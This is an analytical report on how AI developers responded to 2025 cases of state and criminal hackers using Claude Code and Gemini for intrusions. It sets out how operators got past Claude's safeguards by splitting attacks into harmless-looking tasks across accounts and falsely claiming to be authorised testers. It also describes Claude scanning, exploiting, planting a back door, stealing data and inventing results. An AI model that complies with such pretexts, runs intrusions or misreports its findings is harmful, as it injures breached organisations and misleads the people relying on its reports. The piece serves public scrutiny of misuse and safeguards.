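# How the 2025 reports of AI-run intrusions changed AI developers' cyber safeguards and commitments

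## What developers had promised about cyber misuse before the reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop language models that can write and, increasingly, run computer code, and they publish accounts of hackers who misuse those models. Two accounts from November 2025 described more serious misuse than earlier ones. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Google reported malware that sends prompts to a language model while running. Over the following year, the companies tightened their safeguards against hacking and revised some of their published policies.

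Over the months when developers tightened their safeguards, the models were also getting better at hacking and legislators were writing new laws. The order of events is therefore weak evidence that the two reports caused the tightening. Judging the reports' effect has to start from what the companies were already doing, and had promised, in mid-2025.

### Coding tools and intrusion campaigns

Claude Code is an agentic coding tool, meaning a product in which a language model writes code, runs commands and uses other software over many steps with little human input. An ordinary chatbot only gives the user code. In Claude Code, the user states a goal and the model proposes a command. The surrounding software runs the command on a computer and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. This repeats until the job is finished or the user steps in.

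The same loop works for breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a China-linked hacker who was researching how to build one by hand. The loop would give a model the output of Nmap (a program that scans a network for ways in), have the model write the next commands, then send it the results and ask for more.

Espionage campaigns by state-linked groups follow a fairly regular course. The group starts with reconnaissance, working out which of the target's machines face the internet and which employees might open a malicious email. It then breaks in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw. The first computer it reaches rarely holds the data it wants, so it moves through the network, gaining wider access rights as it goes. Finally, it copies the data out, ideally without anyone noticing.

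Much of this is dull technical work, and hackers ask chatbots for help with it, as office workers do with their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a study of how government-backed hackers used Google's chatbot Gemini, gives examples from throughout the course of an intrusion. Hackers asked about a target's network ranges and about advanced phishing techniques. They also asked for a command to find administrators' addresses on the server that manages a network's logins, and for a way to upload large files to OneDrive.

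### What attackers did and what models can do

That study is a threat-intelligence report, a company's published account of real misuse based on its logs, malware samples or investigations. Google Threat Intelligence Group started with hacking groups it already tracked, matched their technical signals to activity on Google's platforms, and examined the prompts, partly with a language model.

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a task under controlled conditions and score the result. In cybersecurity, the task is often a capture-the-flag test, in which the model must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string.

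Threat-intelligence reports are evidence of what attackers did, while evaluations are evidence of what a model can do, and neither is a good guide to the other. A model may pass hard tests for months before any criminal uses those abilities. A skilled group may do real damage with a model that fails the tests, because its members supply the skill the model lacks. Threat-intelligence reports also miss groups that no analyst tracks. Google's analysts made part of this point when they complained that most discussion of AI misuse rested on theoretical research, which may not match what hackers do in practice.

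### Four levels of response

A developer that learns of misuse, or of a model's ability to assist it, can respond at four levels:

- It can ban accounts. This is quick, but it comes after the misuse, and a banned user can open another account or run a model on their own hardware. Some of the China-linked users whom OpenAI banned in June 2025 had been asking ChatGPT for help in setting up local models such as DeepSeek.
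- It can detect and block misuse, mainly with classifiers, which are models that label prompts, outputs or whole sessions as likely misuse. It can also train the main model to refuse.
- It can restrict who gets a capability. Under a trusted-access programme, vetted security professionals receive help that the company refuses to ordinary users.
- It can publish a capability threshold, a defined level of model ability, and promise not to release a model at that level without stated safeguards.

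Bans, blocking and access limits are operational safeguards, which are measures a company takes whether or not a policy requires them. A published threshold is a written commitment in a document called a safety framework.

Developers often improve detection when they ban an account. In a misuse report from August, Anthropic (2025) described a hacker who appeared to depend on Claude to produce working malware. The company banned the account, alerted its partners and introduced new methods for detecting when users upload, modify or generate malware.

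Written thresholds need not change with them, because the frameworks cover catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and says that OpenAI's other safety measures cover many lesser harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) likewise leaves fraud and similar abuse to a separate Usage Policy. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter measures than the framework specifies.

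If a spy steals documents from a dozen companies, a developer might therefore have good reason to ban accounts and retrain classifiers but none to change its framework. Conversely, if a developer lowers a threshold in its framework and none of its models has reached the new level, users won't notice any difference.

### The three frameworks in mid-2025

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, and nine of those had set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the non-profit that proposed the idea of such frameworks. The three companies discussed here treated hacking quite differently.

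Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, set thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Cyber operations were the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation". Anthropic promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, document notable results, and consider tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber abilities. It said that the right threshold wasn't yet clear, and that the same abilities might help defenders enough to make a higher standard unnecessary. METR was still listing version 2.2 in December, so Anthropic introduced its new malware detection in August without a new written threshold.

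Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, made cybersecurity one of three tracked categories and set two thresholds for it. A model counts as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI promised not to release such a model without robust safeguards against misuse. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. At that level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it published the framework, it judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards,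 could not yet pose severe cyber risks.

Google DeepMind also had two such levels, in version 2.0 of its framework, dated 4 February 2025. A model reaches the first, cyber autonomy, when it can drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security. The second concerns uplift, or how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools already available. A model reaches it when it can cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024. DeepMind planned regular "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the level. An alert would lead to a closer assessment and a response plan, which might include putting release on hold. The commitment was loose, because DeepMind wrote mostly of what it intended or recommended, and warned that its adoption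 of these protocols might depend on whether other developers did the same. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a later analysis, version 3.0 replaced this text in September 2025.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI's thresholds early on, calling the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also objected that OpenAI had defined High in terms of automation, when a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it automated anything. The post still expressed relatively little concern about misuse, on the grounds that small incidents would probably happen and be noticed before large ones.

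These definitions differ in how clearly they cover a campaign of quiet data theft. Google DeepMind gave the removal of sensitive information from well-defended organisations as an example of a high-impact attack, so its definition plainly covers theft. Anthropic wrote of "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", which sounds like sabotage, though its examples included large intrusions that are hard to detect. OpenAI's phrase "cyber operations" is broad enough to include spying, but the company set a very high bar for severe harm.

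All three documents tie new safeguards mainly to what a model can do and give real incidents a secondary role, which matters for explaining what caused the later changes. Google DeepMind named misuse incidents among the things to consider when it reviewed its safeguards. OpenAI called past deployment experience an important source of information about existing risks, but added that some safeguards must guard against harms that have never happened. Anthropic said it chose its priority capabilities using commissioned research, outside experts, forecasters, and internal and external discussions, and did not list misuse on its own platform as a source. If the companies followed these documents exactly, they would update their classifiers quickly after a spectacular intrusion but change their thresholds slowly, if at all.

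### What earlier misuse reports had found

The misuse reports published up to mid-2025 put little pressure on developers to change this arrangement. OpenAI began publishing such reports in February 2024. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the company said that it had closed accounts associated with state-affiliated groups and that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work.

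Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, in much more detail. It found that government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. Iranian groups were the heaviest users, and one of them, APT42, which specialises in phishing, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian activity. The analysts compared the Chinese groups' use to that of an IT administrator trying to streamline or automate routine tasks. North Korean users drafted cover letters and researched jobs, probably to help place undercover IT workers in Western companies. Russian groups made little use of Gemini, mostly for coding tasks such as translating publicly available malware into another programming language.

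The analysts concluded that hackers were becoming more productive but were not yet developing new capabilities. They compared the models to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that attackers have long used. Like those toolkits, the models gave skilled attackers a helpful framework and let less skilled ones learn and build tools faster. Attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards were weak. One group pasted in a publicly available jailbreak prompt (text meant to make a model ignore its safety training) and asked for code to flood a website with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session.

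The finding that attackers gained no new abilities seems sound, but only for what the analysts could observe. They studied the Gemini web application, a chatbot that doesn't run commands for its user, and could see only the groups they already knew how to track. They reported that Gemini refused the more elaborate and the openly malicious requests. Attackers may therefore have gained no new abilities because the model had none to give, because the refusals worked, or because they had not tried very hard. The prompts alone aren't enough to tell which. The analysts expected the threat to change as new models and agentic systems appeared.

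After its June 2025 investigation of China-linked accounts, OpenAI likewise found no evidence in its logs that its models had given those users anything they could not have obtained from public sources. Google and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot inspect their logs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), published in April, describes a user with limited coding skills who, with Claude's help, went from simple scripts to a polished program for generating malware that security software would miss. Anthropic banned the user but could not confirm that anyone had deployed the malware. The case shows that the productivity finding depends heavily on the user's skill, because Claude gave this user a capability that was new to him, though not to a state intelligence service. Anthropic concluded that AI might let less sophisticated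 actors work at a level previously open only to more proficient ones. It also warned that users were starting to run complex abuse systems semi-autonomously, although its example was a network of more than a hundred social media accounts pushing political messages rather than a hacking operation.

The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) still described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) revised the group's January conclusion. It reported that hackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity and were now using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations.

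## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

A few months before Anthropic caught GTG-1002, it caught another intruder using Claude Code inside victims' networks. Anthropic later used that case as a baseline for assessing the espionage campaign. Both intruders told Claude much the same lie.

### The extortion case of summer 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal whom the company calls GTG-2002. The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, whereas ransomware gangs usually encrypt files and sell back the key. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations that the operation may have affected in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

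Claude Code did much of the technical work. It scanned thousands of VPN endpoints (gateways that staff use to reach an office network from outside) and picked out the vulnerable ones. During live break-ins, it found the important servers and extracted login details. It also disguised the criminal's tools so that antivirus software would miss them. It then sorted the stolen records, read the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note tailored to each victim. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

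Anthropic's accounts differ on how much people directed the summer operation. In November, the company wrote that they had been "very much in the loop", but in August it had stressed the opposite. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of its August report, describes Claude as making both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to remarks reprinted by the security site OODA Loop.

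Anthropic's accounts of the summer and autumn cases can probably both be true. In the summer case, the criminal supplied preferred methods and target priorities, and Claude Code gave what Anthropic called real-time assistance, which suggests that a person was at the keyboard keeping the work going. But Anthropic described the use of AI as unprecedented in both cases, so the change between them may be smaller than it appears from the November report.

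### Detection and scale

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated detection systems flagged suspicious activity, and staff began to investigate. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that December that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026).

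Anthropic investigated for another ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. Some accounts may have kept working for part of that time if the bans came one by one. The company disclosed the campaign on 13 November in a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter post of the same title (2025).

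The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four. In some cases the attackers stole sensitive information. Anthropic did not name the victims. It told the newspaper that the attackers had not breached the US government, but wouldn't comment on whether they had tried.

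Anthropic attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. As evidence, Graham cited a list of targets that matched known Chinese interests and the network that the group used to hide its origin. He also said the operators kept Chinese working hours, including a lunch break, and took Chinese national holidays off. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China.

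### The software around the model

A person normally gives Claude Code each new goal, but in this campaign a framework written by the operators usually did. It tracked each attack's progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next, and assigned separate jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each instance did its job with standard security tools and returned the result, which shaped the next request.

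People built this framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called that work the hardest part of the entire system. Once the framework existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

Anthropic's full report isn't quite consistent about how Claude and the software framework around it divided the planning. In one passage, Anthropic describes Claude breaking a complex attack into smaller tasks and handing them to other instances. In the next, it calls Claude an "execution engine" and describes the framework managing the sequence. The published description therefore doesn't establish how much judgement Claude exercised.

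### What Claude did and what people decided

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, target selection, human operators did almost all the work. They chose the organisations, entered them into the framework, and persuaded Claude to take part.

Claude did most of the work in the next phase, reconnaissance. It catalogued each target's systems, studied how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses. It worked on several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. At one organisation that the group broke into, it mapped the whole internal network and picked out high-value systems such as databases. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude reported what it had found and did not go on to test those systems until a person had reviewed the list.

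Anthropic gives a timed example of the third phase, finding and testing vulnerabilities. Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. It then researched ways to exploit the flaw, wrote the code, confirmed that it worked and produced a report. A human read the findings and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to get in and began listing what it could reach from inside. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the human's took two to ten minutes.

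Once inside, Claude collected login details from internal services and configuration files, tried them on other systems, and worked out which systems each one opened. People reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could use them on particularly sensitive systems.

Anthropic's other timed example comes from the fifth phase, data collection, where it saw Claude act with the most autonomy. Over two to six hours, Claude logged into a database with stolen credentials, mapped its structure, extracted account details and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords, which an attacker can try to crack), and identified the accounts with the widest access rights. It created a new user account as a back door, downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. A human then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the summary and approving what the group would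 finally take.

In that example, Claude had already planted the back door and downloaded the data before the operator looked at anything, so the operator's oversight was limited to approving the last step. If the operators consented to those actions earlier, they presumably did so in their general instructions, not in a decision about this database.

The last phase, documentation, ran throughout the campaign. Claude kept structured files on the services it discovered, the credentials it collected and the progress of each attack. These files let an operator resume after an interruption or pass the work to a colleague. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its lasting access to other teams after getting the intelligence it wanted. People presumably made that decision, though Anthropic says little about it.

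Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that these were mostly brief replies telling the AI to continue or not to continue, or asking if it was sure.

### How the operators got past Claude's safeguards

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. GTG-1002 got around this training by splitting up the work to hide its purpose and by lying about who was asking. It did not need to break into Anthropic or tamper with the model.

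Most steps of an intrusion look harmless on their own. Security staff routinely scan their own servers, check whether old passwords still work and search databases for sensitive records. The framework gave Claude such tasks one at a time, without the context that would have shown their purpose. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group also spread the work over many accounts, with separate instances of Claude handling different parts of the attacks.

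This is a problem for a developer whose safeguards judge one request at a time. A model trained to refuse malicious requests may not refuse any of them, and a classifier that reads a single prompt, or even a single session, may not flag anything, because the evidence is in the combination of requests. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. A system that relies on such a pattern can't detect an attack until some of the pattern has appeared, which may be part of why the group had time to get into several networks first. To catch this sort of campaign sooner, a developer has to connect activity across sessions and accounts that the attackers have deliberately kept separate.

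The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Companies do pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these testers use many of the same techniques as spies. The difference is that testers have the owner's permission, which a model can't verify from the text of a conversation. The extortionist of the summer had exploited the same problem by telling Claude Code in its standing instructions that the job was authorised security testing under official support contracts.

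Better detection of malicious wording does little against users who lie about who they are, because an honest tester would use the same wording. A developer can refuse to help anyone with security testing, which also shuts out the defenders it hopes to help, or it can verify users' identities outside the conversation, as trusted-access programmes aim to do. Apart from the bans, Anthropic's immediate response was to improve its cyber classifiers and start building early-detection systems for autonomous attacks.

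### What the "80 to 90 percent" figure measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude independently carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tactical work, meaning hands-on tasks such as scanning, writing exploits, testing credentials and sorting data. Graham said that in the other 10 to 20 percent, people reviewed Claude's output and told it what to do next.

Anthropic's full report applies the 80 to 90 percent figure to tactical work, but its shorter post says that the group used AI to perform that share "of the campaign", which sounds like a larger claim. The full report's narrower wording is the one to rely on. Anthropic estimated the figure from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, and didn't explain whether it was counting requests, tasks or hours.

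At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (In its shorter post, Anthropic first put the rate at thousands per second, then corrected it the next day.) Anthropic argued that this tempo proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance. The tempo does rule out a person typing each request, but a conventional script can also send requests very fast, so speed alone can't show how many of the decisions were Claude's. Anthropic also reported that far more data went into Claude than text came out. This evidence is more specific to a language model, and it fits a model reading through stolen files better than one writing explanations for a human.

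The timed examples suggest that Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20 percent for the human share of the work did not measure hours. Pairing the shortest human review with the shortest run by Claude, and the longest with the longest, puts the human share of the working time at only about 3 to 5 percent. The figure could still refer to time if people spent a good deal of it on things the examples leave out.

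The figure evidently excludes the work of building the framework, which came before any tactical operations. A group starting from scratch would have to build or obtain such a framework before it could automate anything.

The figure also doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to the campaign's success. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, and the figure includes tasks Claude performed against targets it never breached. The share of tasks doesn't reflect their importance either. An operator who spots a false finding or picks a poorly defended target may contribute more to the result than several hundred scans. So the percentage doesn't show that Claude was responsible for 80 to 90 percent of what the group stole, or that the group would have stolen 80 to 90 percent less without it.

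Graham offered another estimate that comes closer to measuring uplift. He told Congress that the group had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator, though he called the estimate preliminary. Klein also thought the job would otherwise have taken about ten people. That is a large saving in labour, but a state intelligence service can presumably find ten hackers, so GTG-1002 probably gained speed and the ability to pursue more targets at once. In that respect, the campaign fits Google's January 2025 finding about productivity better than the November report's dramatic tone suggests.

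### The limits Anthropic reported

Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. It did not claim the attack was fully autonomous, and its report explains why it wasn't.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

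Graham said that false results forced operators to spend more time carefully validating everything Claude claimed. That is hard to reconcile with the timed examples, in which a human read and approved hours of work in minutes. Perhaps Anthropic chose examples that went smoothly, or perhaps the operators checked less carefully than they should have and some intrusions failed as a result. Anthropic published no error rate, so there is no way to tell how much the fabrications hindered the group.

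Graham also counted the stops for human approval as a limit. It isn't clear from his testimony whether Claude was unable to continue without a human or the operators chose to include the stops. If the operators chose them, another group could leave them out, so a developer could take some comfort in the stops only if they reflected a limit of the model.

Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. The operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional testers also use, including network scanners and password crackers, and focused their own programming on connecting these tools to Claude. Outside critics emphasized the familiar techniques and the lack of technical detail needed to check Anthropic's account.

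A later study by Anthropic staff supports the idea that the group's techniques did not set it apart. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100. It had used 30 of the catalogued techniques, which was above the median of 16 but about as many as dozens of users with medium scores, and fewer than some low-risk users. The paper attributes the difference to orchestration, meaning the way the group used an AI agent to link many stages of an attack into one operation.

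Anthropic devised the score, which includes an assessment of how much the model contributed to the harm, so a campaign that Anthropic already regarded as exceptionally autonomous was likely to score high. The count of techniques doesn't have that problem. The study also found that only 54 of the 832 users, or 6.5 percent, had used Claude to move through a network after breaking in. GTG-1002's use of Claude for this was therefore unusual among Claude users, although moving through a network is routine for hackers.

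The use of ordinary tools is fairly good news for defenders, who already know how to look for them, but bad news for AI developers, because a method that needs no secret malware is easy to copy. In November 2025 Anthropic predicted that the approach could spread rapidly, and by September 2026 it reported that this had happened. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of the most notable cases from the previous months, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used the same operating model.

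## How well the campaign report stands up

Nearly all the public evidence about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic's own logs. Security researchers began objecting the day after Anthropic published its report. Their main complaints were that nobody else could check the account and that it made familiar techniques sound new.

### One company's logs

A threat-intelligence report normally includes indicators of compromise, traces such as an attacker's network address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Other organisations search their own records for these traces to see whether the same intruder has targeted them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that Anthropic's report had "no indicators of compromise". A specialist who writes as djnn listed other things it lacked, including tool names and a mapping to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Djnn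 said the paper "smells like bullshit", the technology news site The Stack reported. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender said in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* that Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without evidence that others could verify.

Klein replied, through CyberScoop, that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it has information-sharing agreements with, but hadn't wanted to make them public. There are reasonable grounds for withholding them. Publishing network addresses would show the attackers what Anthropic had found, and publishing prompts would give imitators a tested way past Claude's training. The group also used mostly common open-source tools, so file fingerprints would also have flagged honest testers using the same programs.

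These reasons don't explain everything Anthropic left out, and it could probably have published more in 2025. Its staff later counted 30 catalogued techniques in GTG-1002's activity, and listing them would have revealed little sensitive information. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic published network addresses and domains from several other campaigns.

The logs record what operators asked Claude and what Claude did, but not what the operators did elsewhere. They also contain Claude's false claims of success, so a break-in that Claude reported may not have happened. Anthropic wrote that it had validated a handful of successful intrusions, but did not explain how.

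The security firm Volexity had the opposite problem when it investigated a China-linked group that it calls UTA0388. Its October 2025 report included indicators, but according to The Stack, Volexity had to infer the use of language models from the attacks themselves, which came quickly, varied a great deal and included nonsensical decisions. Ideally, investigators would match a victim's records to the AI company's logs. Anthropic's partners may have done this privately, but other readers have to take Anthropic's account on trust.

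Some apparent outside confirmation only repeats Anthropic's account, with errors. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, Lee treats the campaign as established fact and says it had about 30 American targets, whereas Anthropic had reported roughly 30 targets across several countries. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and hacking groups, says in its entry *GTG-1002* that the campaign lasted 18 months. That figure isn't in Anthropic's report, and it fits badly with Graham's testimony that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

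Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The company sells AI models, and its report advised security teams to try AI for defence. The BBC pointed out that AI and security companies both benefit when people believe that hackers are using AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had released such models, so LeCun had an interest too.

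Anthropic admitted that attackers had fooled Claude with a simple lie, that they had broken into several organisations before the company stopped them, and that Claude had invented results. It would probably have left these details out if it had only wanted an advertisement, so outright fabrication is unlikely. Anthropic could still have exaggerated, because a story about spies choosing Claude makes the product look good, even though it embarrasses the people who built the safeguards.

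The Stack recalled that Anthropic had overstated Claude's hacking ability before. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then its head of information security, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex software flaws with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience. The one factual error Anthropic has acknowledged about GTG-1002 was also in the version for general readers.

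### What Anthropic changed after publication

That error was the rate of "thousands of requests per second" in the original blog post. The full report had given several per second from the start, so the correction made the post match the analysts' finding.

The correction cut the implied peak rate by a factor of hundreds. At five requests per second, a group can send 3,000 requests in ten minutes. The operation now looks much smaller than the original figure suggested, although even the lower rate is too fast for someone typing by hand.

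Anthropic's wording on who was responsible also varies, though its list of corrections doesn't mention this. In the summary of the full report, it states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation. In the blog post, it presents this as an assessment made with high confidence. By September 2026, Anthropic was using the weaker phrase "suspected state-sponsored" in a report. It didn't explain the change, but it also used "suspected" for other state-sponsored groups in that report, so this is more likely its standard wording than a sign that it had become less confident.

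Anthropic's full report and blog post still differ on at least one point. According to the full report, the operators said that they worked for legitimate security firms, but according to the blog post, they told Claude that it worked for one. Either lie might have worked, but Anthropic had the prompts and could have determined which one the operators used.

### Whether a Chinese state group was responsible

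The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he wasn't familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, one of China's intelligence services. Like Graham, he pointed to the operators' office hours and holidays. He said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

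The overlap in infrastructure is the most useful of these clues because other security firms track the earlier groups and could recognise it. The working hours are much weaker evidence because they suggest a time zone and a regular job, which would also fit a private contractor or someone imitating one.

Others asked why Chinese spies would use an American model. The security researcher known as the Grugq wondered why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group would do better to build something in-house, where no American company could watch. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted attention, as a message to Washington, which would explain why a Chinese group chose Claude.

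The use of Claude is poor evidence against the Chinese attribution, because hackers with state links do use American models, even if that is unwise. OpenAI had already banned China-linked accounts, and Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that Chinese hackers used Claude against Vietnamese telecommunications providers and government databases. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group using Claude against Ukrainian and other European targets. These groups may find the better model worth the risk, or may expect to replace any account they lose.

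### Whether Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work

In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the figure. She argued that complex phases of an attack are still hard to link without people checking the results, and gave Claude's invented credentials as an example of why. She called the operation "a hybrid model", with an AI coordinating the work under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought Anthropic had probably overstated parts of the story.

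Much of this is consistent with what Anthropic reported. Anthropic's figure covers only tactical work, and the company did not claim that the operation was fully autonomous. Ajao himself said some details seemed credible, including how the operators split up tasks, the need to correct false findings and the small number of successful break-ins.

Outside evidence also suggests that a model could do this kind of work. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former chief information security officer, told the House Committee on Homeland Security about a Stanford study of an AI agent that looked for weaknesses in a live network. The agent outperformed nine of the ten professionals who took part, even though only 82 percent of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. This weakens Mitrokotsa's inference from Claude's errors, but it can't show what share of the work Claude did for GTG-1002.

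Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate that share, because the company published neither a count of tasks nor a sample of the logs. The experts in Live Science mostly thought the exact number mattered little, because even partial automation lets a group attack more targets. That seems right for defenders, but how much of the work the model did matters more to an AI developer, because banning an account does much more damage to an operation that relies on the model than to one that uses it for occasional tasks.

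### Whether the campaign was a first

In the title of its report, Anthropic describes the campaign as the first reported case of AI-orchestrated espionage. In the text, it says it believes the campaign is also the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale.

The Stack objected that Volexity and OpenAI had already reported China-linked hackers using AI, but neither had reported a model carrying out most stages of an intrusion. Volexity concluded only that the group it reported on used language models to assist its operations, and OpenAI described users writing basic malware components. Earlier in 2025, New York University researchers had built a similar framework that used ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, but that was an academic project.

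Anthropic's own extortion case from August 2025 is a better candidate for the first such attack. It involved at least 17 organisations, and Klein said at the time that Claude was running the operation from end to end. The case doesn't contradict the report's title, because extortion isn't espionage. The report's broader claim holds only if a person directed the extortion attacks much more closely than the espionage campaign, and Anthropic's accounts differ on how closely a person directed them.

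Both claims also cover only documented cases. An earlier campaign of this kind could have gone unreported, for example if the group ran its own model, as Saade would have expected, and so left no logs with an AI company.

### What Claude added to existing tools

Hackers automated their work long before language models. Beaumont said the techniques in Anthropic's report were off the shelf and defenders already had ways to detect them. Mitrokotsa thought existing frameworks and scripts could have made the work similarly efficient. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted in The Stack, complained that attackers still wreck badly defended organisations with simple scripts.

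Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, replied in Live Science to critics who focused on the techniques. He called the attacks trivial and said the worrying part was the AI's role in coordinating them. Coates made the same distinction to Congress. A script does what its author anticipated, but Claude could read an unfamiliar database, decide which records mattered and write code for the next step. Without Claude, a group with several targets would need people to do that for each network.

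Those tasks are a plausible source of uplift, but Anthropic didn't compare the campaign with one that used conventional automation. It also didn't name the scanners and other tools that Claude operated, so outsiders can't tell what Claude contributed beyond those tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Anthropic estimated that Claude replaced a team of about ten, but this doesn't show how much Claude added over conventional automation, because a group with good scripts might not have needed ten people either.

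Saade agreed that Claude gave the attackers speed and scale, but asked whether those advantages were enough to make hackers prefer language models to other automation, given the models' faults. By September 2026, many of the attackers that Anthropic investigated evidently thought the advantages were enough.

### Whether the method spread

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It supports the prediction that GTG-1002's approach would spread, though the cases vary a lot in how much the AI did on its own.

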